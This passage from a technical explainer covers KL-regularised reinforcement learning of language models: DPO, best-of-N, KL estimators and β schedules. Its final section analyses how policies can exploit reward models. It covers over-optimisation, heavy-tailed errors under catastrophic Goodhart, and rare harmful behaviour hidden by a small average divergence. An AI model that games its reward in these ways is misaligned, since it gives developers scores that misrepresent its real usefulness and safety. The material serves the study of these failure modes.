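In RLVR, right answers often earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. Subtracting 1 from both rewards makes the likelihood, exp(r/β), equal to 1 for a right answer and exp(−1/β) for a wrong one. The optimum is therefore the reference policy conditioned on passing a check that accepts every right answer, but also accepts 37% of wrong ones at β = 1, 14% at β = 0.5 and 0.005% at β = 0.1. As β falls to zero, the share of wrong answers accepted also falls to zero, and the optimum tends to the reference policy conditioned on correct answers, which Dymetman calls the filtered model.

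The paper's example has five possible answers, and the first three are correct. The table gives the optimum for several values of β.

| β | Probabilities of the three right answers | Probability of each wrong answer | Accuracy | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.25 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.15, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.13 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.18, 0.39, 0.32 | 0.06 | 88% | 0.33 |
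| 0.2 | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.003 | 99.3% | 0.65 |
| Limit at zero | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 0 | 100% | 0.69 |

The right answers keep their relative probabilities at every β, so the second is still 2.2 times as likely as the first. The divergence never exceeds −log A₁, where A₁ is the reference policy's accuracy. Here the bound is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

If β is exactly zero, however, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, as in the earlier example of training without a penalty. A policy that always gives the first answer is 2.30 nats from the reference, so with even a very small penalty it scores lower than the filtered model.

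A small β also has a drawback, which Dymetman illustrates by comparing two imperfect policies. The first is close to the filtered model but is only 93% accurate. The second is 98% accurate but gives the third answer 88% of the time. Their divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so the second policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064. This ranking does no harm if training can reach the tilted distribution, but if the network cannot represent that distribution, the policy can collapse onto a few answers.

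The same β produces different accuracies on different prompts. For a target accuracy μ, the required value is

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A₁)/A₁ )

Reaching 90% accuracy requires a β of 0.23 when the reference policy starts at 10%, but the larger β of 0.46 is enough when it starts at 50%. With β fixed at 0.23, the optimal policy reaches about 99% accuracy on a prompt where the reference policy is right half the time, but only about 7.5% where it is right one time in a thousand. The KL penalty can thus keep accuracy low on hard problems even with unlimited sampling and a perfect optimiser. Dymetman therefore recommends specifying the target accuracy instead of β, which requires an estimate of the starting accuracy.

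The shortfall from the optimum also simplifies for these rewards. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, show that if training moves along the family of tilted distributions, the remaining divergence KL(π‖π*) equals that between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are the current and target accuracies. At a current accuracy of 70% and a target of 90%, it is 0.15 nats, however many right answers there are. Real training may leave this family, in which case the divergence also depends on how the policy divides its probability among right answers.

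### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the optimum also works in reverse. Given a reference policy and a tilted distribution, it recovers the reward that would have produced it:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses this exact solution to fit a policy to human preferences without training a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning.

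Their method, usually called DPO, starts from the same assumption as most reward models, the Bradley–Terry model. It takes the probability that a person prefers response a to response b to be σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Substituting the formula for the reward makes β log Z(x) cancel, because both responses answer the same prompt. This is fortunate, since Z is the part nobody can compute. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with w for the preferred response and l for the other:

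loss = −log σ( β log[ π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x) ] − β log[ π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x) ] )

In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, the log-ratios between the tilted distribution and the reference are −0.56, 0.44 and 1.44. Adding log Z, which is 0.56, recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The differences between the log-ratios equal the differences between the rewards even without log Z, and preferences depend only on these differences.

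Rafailov and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to this form does not limit the preferences or optimal policies they can produce. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and every group of such equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref).

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the model predicts even odds for every pair and the loss is 0.69. Each gradient step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs that the policy's implied reward ranks wrongly, and without this weighting the model could degenerate.

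In the loss, β determines how far the policy must move to fit a given preference. If people prefer w to l 80% of the time, the policy's odds of w against l must rise fourfold from their reference value at β = 1, but about a million-fold (4¹⁰) at β = 0.1.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than standard RLHF and did at least as well on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The two methods have the same optimum only under ideal conditions, in which the Bradley–Terry model holds, the comparisons cover the relevant responses, and the network is flexible enough.

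Real datasets often contain only one judgement per pair. For any β, the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, so the exact minimum can lie arbitrarily far from the reference. Identity preference optimisation, a 2024 variant, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption, and Kim and colleagues say it keeps the KL regularisation effective.

The cancellation also fails for unfinished responses. In the many-step view, the reward formula gains a term for the value of the point each piece of text has reached. For two complete responses to the same prompt, only the prompt's term remains, and it cancels because it is the same for both. Two partial solutions have usually reached different points, and Kim and colleagues show that their terms do not cancel. A developer who collects preferences between individual reasoning steps therefore cannot simply apply the DPO loss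 to them.

### Best-of-N as another route

Best-of-N sampling also trades divergence from the reference for reward, without changing any weights. If F(y) is the probability that a response drawn from the reference policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower, then without ties best-of-N produces y with probability

F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

In the three-response example, N = 4 gives probabilities of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19, an average reward of 0.95 and a KL divergence of 0.46 nats. The tilted distribution with the same divergence has an average reward of 0.99. No policy with that divergence can have a higher average reward, because its value of J would then exceed the maximum.

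Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log N − (N − 1)/N, which researchers had long used as the exact divergence of best-of-N from the reference, is only an upper bound. At N = 16 the bound is 1.84 nats, but if a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any N. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the N draws, which is usually the case for long responses but may not be for short answers to factual questions. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats.

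Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, while the tilted distribution also depends on the size of the differences in reward. Raising C's reward from 2 to 10 in the example would leave best-of-N unchanged. When each individual response is very unlikely, best-of-N multiplies its reference probability by N · F(y)ᴺ⁻¹. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares this ratio with the tilted distribution's ratio. The two ratios are equal if the reward is log F(y) and β is 1/(N − 1), so best-of-N is the exact optimum for a reward based on a response's rank among the reference policy's outputs.

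When rewards are right-or-wrong and ties are broken at random, best-of-N always produces a tilted distribution, because it preserves the relative probabilities of the right answers. In the five-answer example, N = 3 raises the accuracy to 87.5%, as a β of 0.51 would.

For other rewards, small changes bring best-of-N closer to the optimum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) picks one of the N responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always keeping the best. The KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the distribution of the chosen response shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the best response but draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, which comes very close to the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

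All these methods need a lot of compute at large divergences. Ziegler and colleagues trained their sentiment model to a divergence of 10 nats. By the upper bound, best-of-N would need at least 60,000 samples per response to move that far. Training uses most of its compute once, whereas best-of-N has to draw N samples for every response. Some developers therefore fine-tune a model on its own best-of-N outputs, as Meta did for Llama 2.

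## How the KL penalty is computed, weakened or left out

The exact KL penalty is a sum over every possible response, so a training program has to estimate it from the responses the policy generates. Developers can choose among several formulas for the estimate, and two formulas with the same average can push the policy in opposite directions. Some developers weaken the penalty over time or drop it.

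### Three estimates of one divergence

For a sampled token or response, let ρ = π_ref/π be the reference policy's probability divided by the current policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three estimators of the reverse KL from samples of the current policy:

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The first is the quantity averaged in the definition of the KL divergence, so its average is exactly right, but single values are noisy and often negative. The second is never negative, but its average is slightly wrong. The third adds ρ − 1 to the first. This leaves the average unchanged, because the average of ρ over the policy's own samples is one. It also makes every value at least zero, because log ρ never exceeds ρ − 1.

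Suppose the policy is the biased coin from the earlier example, which lands heads with probability 0.9, and the reference is the fair coin. The true KL divergence is 0.368 nats.

| Estimator | Value after heads | Value after tails | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.337 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.674 |

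The advantage of k3 is largest when the two distributions are close. In Schulman's test with two normal distributions 0.005 nats apart, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true divergence, while those of k2 and k3 were 1.42 times. At 0.5 nats the figures were 2 for k1 and 1.7 for k3, and the average of k2 was off by 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 appears to be strictly better, but in the coin example it varies slightly more than k1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that the variance of k3 can be infinite if the policy has made some of the reference's common outputs very rare.

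Amini and colleagues reduce the noise in another way. At each position of a sampled response, they replace the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact KL over the whole vocabulary, computed from the two networks' next-token probabilities. The remaining noise comes only from sampling the prefixes.

### Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the penalty more than its value. A change in the weights affects the average of an estimator k in two ways, by changing the value of k for each response and by changing how often the policy produces that response:

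∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π]

If a developer adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed and computes only the first term. If the developer subtracts k from the reward, the software treats k as a fixed number and computes only the second term. For the biased coin, the table shows the gradient of the penalty with respect to the score of heads under each choice. The correct reverse-KL gradient is 0.198. Positive entries move the policy back toward the fair coin.

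| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| k3 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

When k1 is used in the loss, its gradient doesn't depend on the reference policy, because the reference's probabilities don't depend on the weights being trained. The gradient is just ∇log π, which averages to zero because probabilities sum to one, so the term adds noise without moving the policy toward the reference. The biased estimator k2 gives exactly the right gradient in the loss, while the unbiased k3 gives the gradient of the forward KL. Tang and Munos derive all three results in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025).

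With k3 in the reward, the coin moves away from the reference. The penalty is largest after tails, which the policy already produces too rarely, so training makes tails even rarer. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, since the two contributions add up to 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198.

The forward-KL gradient also leads to a different optimum. For a one-token response, Tang and Munos give this optimum as β · π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44 under this policy, and 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 under the tilted distribution. With the same β, the policy therefore puts about twice as much probability on C, the response with the highest reward.

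Liu and colleagues trace the difference to the factor that multiplies each sample's gradient, which is −log ρ for the true reverse KL and 1 − ρ when k3 is used in the loss. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.001, the correct factor is 6.8, but k3's is only 1.0. The penalty therefore pushes much too weakly against outputs that are very unlikely under the reference. If the policy gives a token 0.001 and the reference gives it 0.5, the correct factor is −6.2, but k3's is −499, so one such sample can dominate an update.

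### Effects on later tokens

In a language model, each token also changes what can follow. In the earlier two-token example, the two models agree after the first token A but differ by 0.511 nats after B. The full gradient of the penalty discourages B partly because of that later difference. Differentiating the penalty separately at each token omits this effect, even with k2. With k1 in the reward, the program can include it by summing the log-ratios from each token to the end of the response.

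Tang and Munos tested how much this matters by training a model with 8 billion weights to match one with 70 billion. The smaller model started far from its target. With k3 in the loss at each token, the divergence hardly fell. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the gradient for whole responses reduced it faster.

All these results assume samples from the current policy. After several updates on one batch, the samples come from an older policy, and the estimate needs the ratio described earlier to correct for this. A penalty inside the reward is corrected along with the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that the usual penalty in the loss omits this correction.

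### Comparisons on language models

The two most common training methods apply the KL penalty differently. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, typically includes k1 in the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), DeepSeek's method of scoring each response against others to the same prompt, includes k3 in the loss.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with five fresh responses per problem and β between 0.05 and 1. The reference was always the model at the start of training.

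| Penalty | Gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, best scores |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable, lower scores |

In relative terms, at β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama scored 16% higher on mathematics and 4% higher on the science subjects. In a separate test with Qwen, k3 in both the reward and the loss also beat k3 in the loss alone, as the theory predicts.

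These comparisons use the same β for both methods, but that does not make the penalties equally strong. Lower values of β gave higher scores with both methods, so k1 in the reward may have done better partly because it restrained the policy less. Shah and colleagues found that the forward KL from the reference stayed lower with k3 in the loss, which fits this explanation, but they concluded that their measurements did not explain the difference in scores. Tang and Munos avoided the problem by comparing rewards at equal divergence. In their test on mathematics with an 8-billion-weight Llama model and β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar curves. Tang and Munos suggest this happened because the policy stayed so close to the reference that forward and reverse KL were nearly equal.

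Liu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and β = 0.5. Training with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training without a penalty, with none of the instability that Shah and colleagues saw. Both outcomes are compatible with the k1 term contributing only noise. Compared with k3, using k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference and made the rewards less variable.

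Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that putting k1 in the reward made GRPO training collapse at all three model sizes. The apparent conflict with the case for putting k1 in the reward comes from how the methods process rewards. The method Shah and colleagues used only subtracts an average, whereas GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. If every response in a group is correct, the combined rewards differ only in their penalties, so the division cancels β and a β of 0.001 has as much effect as a β of 1.

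Yao and colleagues therefore normalise the original rewards first in their method, FRPO. They then take each token's score and subtract β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end. The table gives the percentage of 2024 AIME problems that each version of Qwen3 solved within 16 attempts.

| Method | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.9 | 21.1 | 35.3 |
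| GRPO without a penalty | 25.8 | 29.4 | 53.1 |
| GRPO, penalty in the loss | 27.2 | 46.5 | 51.3 |
| GRPO, penalty in the reward | collapse | collapse | collapse |
| FRPO | 27.0 | 41.1 | 63.9 |

The correction helped the largest model considerably but not the smaller ones on this test. The theory reliably identifies terms that have no effect or the opposite of the intended one, but it doesn't predict which stable choice will score highest on a given task.

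### Choosing β and keeping pretraining text

The simplest schedule is a constant β. OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT, and DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1-Zero, though their rewards had different scales. A constant β also doesn't fix the distance travelled. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

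new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e), where e = (measured KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

If the target is 10 nats and the policy's KL has reached 15, e is 0.5. The limit cuts this to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. The controller makes runs easier to compare, but the developer still has to choose the target.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI found that the KL penalty alone did not preserve all of GPT-3's abilities. Reinforcement learning lowered results on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. The pretraining term mentioned earlier defines a variant called PPO-ptx, which maximises:

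J(π) + γ · E[ log π(x) ], with x drawn from the pretraining data and γ = 27.8

Mixing pretraining gradients into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning updates reduced its performance drops on benchmarks, though it still trailed GPT-3 on some of them. Raising the KL coefficient β instead reduced the reward substantially and never fully restored performance on two reading-comprehension benchmarks. One likely reason is that the KL penalty compares the two policies only on the prompts used for reinforcement learning, while pretraining text covers many other subjects. GRPO's objective does not include a pretraining-gradient term.

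### Moving the reference

As a policy improves over a long run, a KL penalty measured from the starting model can grow until it blocks further changes. ProRL gives this as the reason for resetting the reference to a recent copy of the policy. Each reset also restarts the optimiser's running averages. According to Liu and colleagues, ProRL used the k2 estimator in the loss, and the resets removed the performance problem that had led others to drop the penalty.

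The closed-form optimum shows what repeated resets allow. If each round of training reaches its optimum before the next reset, the policy after k rounds is

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β)

This is the optimum for the original reference with a penalty weight of β/k. In the three-response example, two rounds at β = 1 raise the probability of C from 0.05 to 0.52, the same as one round at β = 0.5. After ten rounds, C has nearly all the probability. The penalty limits how far the model moves in each round, but there is no fixed limit on its total distance from the original reference.

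Real training stops short of the optimum, so resets and a smaller β can still lead to different policies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the two methods scored equally well on the reward model, as the formula predicts, but resets achieved a significantly higher true reward, which the reward model is meant to approximate. The formula can't explain this gain, so the paper attributes it to the path optimisation takes.

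A more radical version changes the reference continually. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating responses with older copies of the model while others update it. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) measures the divergence from whichever copy generated the response. The training program has already recorded that copy's probabilities, so it needs no separate reference model. This penalty limits how far an update moves the policy from the copy that generated its data, but it doesn't keep the policy near the original model.

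### Training without a penalty

DAPO, a 2025 reinforcement learning recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the KL penalty because its developers thought a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Shah and colleagues note that this also saves memory, since the reference model no longer has to be loaded. Dr. GRPO, a revision of GRPO from the same year, set β to zero. Its developers saw less need to stay near familiar text because an automatic check remains accurate however unusual the responses become, whereas a reward model may not.

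Neither project measured how much removing the KL penalty contributed to its results. DAPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's AIME 2024 score from 30% with ordinary GRPO to 50%, but its published breakdown attributes the gain to other changes, such as discarding prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong.

More direct comparisons give mixed results. Shah and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct did best without a penalty when trained to predict the inputs and outputs of programs. When trained asynchronously on an arithmetic puzzle, the same model became unstable without a penalty, but either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss with β = 0.005 kept it stable. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, a penalty in the loss raised the 4-billion-weight model's AIME result by 17 percentage points and lowered the 30-billion-weight model's by 2. A penalty therefore seems most useful when training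 would otherwise be unstable, for example because the samples are old.

Developers of large open models have also made different choices about the penalty. In late 2025, the Allen Institute omitted it from reinforcement learning for Olmo 3. DeepSeek kept it for V3.2, released at about the same time, but multiplied k3 by the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the sampling policy before differentiating. This supplies the missing half of the gradient and corrects for samples drawn from an older policy. DeepSeek also reported that the best penalty strength varied by subject, and that a weak penalty or none could work better in mathematics.

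### Staying close without a penalty

Without the penalty, the policy doesn't necessarily move as far as it can. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They used dozens of runs with different settings to find each method's best trade-off between the new task and older abilities. For the language model, they measured older abilities with six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while leaving older abilities nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics.

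To find the cause, they built a small task in which many answers are equally correct. A network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so "2" and "8" are both correct for a picture of a 4. They had also trained the network to recognise clothing, and they measured how much of that ability it lost. Forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the initial to the trained policy on the new task, KL(π₀‖π), whichever training method was used. This is a forward KL, the opposite direction from the usual penalty. A quadratic function of this KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on the small task and 71% in the language-model experiments. Lambert quotes the 96% figure as though it covered the method comparisons in general, but it comes from the small task.

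This is because reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own responses, so it mainly reweights what the model already does, while demonstrations can come from any source. In an earlier example, two right responses, A and B, started with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01. Gradient ascent reached 99% accuracy almost entirely by making A more likely, and ended at a reverse KL of 2.21 nats from the starting policy. The closest policy with that accuracy is 2.13 nats away. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that contain only B would reach the same accuracy at 4.50 nats.

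Two further tests support this account. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels for the digit task would move the network least, then fine-tuned it on those labels. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. In the second test, fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. What the model learns to produce therefore matters more than the algorithm used to train it. They also considered whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses wrong answers as well as right ones. A version that reinforced only right answers still moved the model less than fine-tuning did, which points to the source of the responses instead.

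The link between divergence and forgetting looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). The paper also found less forgetting with GRPO than with fine-tuning, but the correlation between KL(π₀‖π) and the loss of other abilities was only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. Measurement error may explain part of the scatter, because each divergence estimate used only 100 examples. The evidence that GRPO causes less forgetting than fine-tuning is thus stronger than the evidence for any rule that predicts forgetting from the KL divergence alone.

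## What staying near the reference does and does not make safe

Developers often treat the KL penalty as a safety measure. They assume that the reference policy behaves acceptably, that the reward is reliable on the kinds of responses the reference produces, and that a small KL divergence keeps the trained policy producing those kinds of responses. If all three assumptions held, training could improve a model without making its behavior dangerous.

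### What a small divergence allows

Suppose a set of responses has probability p under the reference. The closest policy that always answers from this set has a divergence of log(1/p) from the reference, which is 13.8 nats if p is one in a million. That is a lot for one prompt, but developers usually track the average over many prompts. If a policy behaves this way on 1% of prompts and matches the reference on the rest, the average is only 0.14 nats.

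A policy can also show the behaviour occasionally on every prompt. If it does so in a share α of its responses and otherwise follows the reference, the divergence is

KL = α log(α/p) + (1 − α) log( (1 − α)/(1 − p) )

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the first term as an approximation when α is small but much larger than p. The table gives exact values for behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability.

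| Share of the policy's responses | Increase over the reference | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100-fold | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 10,000-fold | 0.08 |
| 10% | 100,000-fold | 1.06 |
| 41% | 410,000-fold | 4.99 |
| 100% | 1,000,000-fold | 13.8 |

A total divergence of five nats, as in the earlier example of a 500-token response, is enough for a behaviour that the reference almost never shows to appear in two out of five responses. At the other end of the table, a hundredfold increase in a rare behaviour changes the average divergence by less than the noise in most estimates, and a batch of 8,192 responses would contain fewer than one example on average. The divergence is also measured only on prompts used in training.

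A large KL divergence from the reference can be harmless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that changes unrelated to the reward can raise the divergence without making responses better or worse. They also note that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

A bound on the likelihood ratio would give a firmer guarantee. If the policy never gives any response more than M times its reference probability, behaviour with reference probability p on a given prompt has probability at most M · p on that prompt. With M = 100, behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference would have at most a 1-in-10,000 chance under the policy.

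If rewards lie between 0 and R, the tilted distribution, which is the exact optimum of KL-regularised training, multiplies any response's reference probability by at most exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000, so behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference could reach 2.2%. At β = 0.02, the bound is useless. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, notes that the argument works for generating text token by token but fails when the environment responds randomly, as it can for an agent. Liu proves a weaker bound for that case: an event with probability p under the optimum has a reference probability of at least a constant times p raised to a power above one, and the power grows with the length of the task divided by β. Real training also stops short of the optimum, so a network's likelihood ratios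 need not satisfy either bound.

### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses that some earlier policy wrote, so its scores should be most accurate on similar text. Measuring how quickly they become unreliable requires the true reward, which is expensive to get from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the small models and scored the results with the large one.

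The small models' scores kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the true reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model and method. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the true reward under reinforcement learning would peak at 1.8 when the KL reached 20 nats, and would be down to 0.8 at 100 nats. The best-of-N formula also passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats.

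Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same KL. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence from the reference than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method may be wasteful or dangerous for another.

The finding most damaging to the safety argument is that when Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, the true reward depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. The penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, as ending training early would have done. At a given KL, it raised the small reward model's score but not the true reward, so they set it to zero in all their other experiments. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. The 2026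 comparison of resets with a smaller β, described in the previous section, found different true rewards at the same reward-model score, so the way a policy is trained does sometimes affect the true reward.

The same curve appears in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the relation between KL and win rate with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

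The simplest kind of noise in the reward cannot explain a decline in the true reward. If the true reward and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a response that scores two points above average has, on average, a true reward one point above average and an error that adds the other point. The true reward grows half as fast as the score, but it never falls. A decline requires noise with a different distribution, such as the heavy-tailed errors discussed below, or errors that depend on what the policy is doing. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that the reward model becomes less accurate as the policy's text becomes less like the reward model's training data, and they give length as an example. If longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy can then write answers far longer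 than any that people preferred.

### Rare responses with enormous errors

The size of the largest errors also matters. Kwa and colleagues write the score as the true value plus an error, and ask what happens if the error is heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the reference policy's responses score above R with probability 1/R³, and a new policy raises this probability to R^(−1/2) but otherwise behaves like the reference. Responses scoring above R then contribute at least R · R^(−1/2) = √R to the new policy's average score.

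| R | Share of responses above R | Added to the average score (at least) | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.034 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0045 |

The score grows without limit while the divergence shrinks to zero. This choice of share works for power-law tails. For heavy tails that fall faster, the general proof raises the share only to c/R, where c can be any number chosen in advance. The gain is then about c, and the divergence still vanishes. In the KL-regularised objective, a heavy-tailed reward also makes the normalising sum Z infinite at every β, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

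If the true value is light-tailed, it cannot keep rising with the score. Kwa and colleagues prove that its average then returns to the reference policy's level as the KL divergence approaches zero. A policy can therefore have an excellent score and almost no KL divergence, but be no more useful than the model it started from. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

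When the reward has light tails under the reference, a large gain in average reward requires a large KL divergence. For example, if the reference exceeded R with probability e^(−R), raising the share of responses above R = 100 to 10% would increase the average reward by about 10 and require a divergence of 9.7 nats. If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β falls. This happens because exp((value + error)/β) splits into a factor for the value and a factor for the error, so the optimal policy favours valuable responses exactly as it would without any error.

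Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. That would explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, although heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models could also explain it. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, errors are large only for responses of near-average quality, so the highest scores go to mediocre responses however strongly the policy is optimised.

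Their measurements of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion weights and Starling with 7 billion, give some reassurance about the tails. On 16,000 responses written by Llama 2 7B Chat, Starling's scores looked roughly normal. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. A computer search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting, since a policy that used the best one 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 points.

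Light-tailed scores are good evidence of light-tailed errors, but only for these two models, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. The theorem shows that harmful policies with a small KL divergence from the reference exist, but training may not find them. A bounded reward, such as the right-or-wrong reward in RLVR, removes the problem of unlimited gains, although a policy can still exploit a check that accepts wrong answers. Bounding a reward can also cause harm. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

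### A reference that predicts a trusted agent

A raw base model is a poor standard of acceptable behaviour. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave models 330 harmful requests. The base version of Llama 2 7B produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them, compared with 0% for the aligned version. For Gemma 7B, the figures were 85.4% and 2.1%. Partly for this reason, developers usually use a fine-tuned model as the reference, and they can also improve the reference through the pretraining data.

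Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a reference may be unsafe to stay near even if it learned only from trusted behaviour. In their argument, the reference model predicts what a trusted agent, such as a careful person, would do, and a policy is trained with a penalty for moving away from the reference. Maximum-likelihood training makes KL(trusted‖reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(policy‖reference) small. But safety depends on KL(policy‖trusted), which can still be infinite. For example, if the trusted agent never takes a certain action and the reference gives it a probability of 1%, KL(trusted‖reference) is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the reference exactly incurs no penalty, but it takes that action once in a hundred times.

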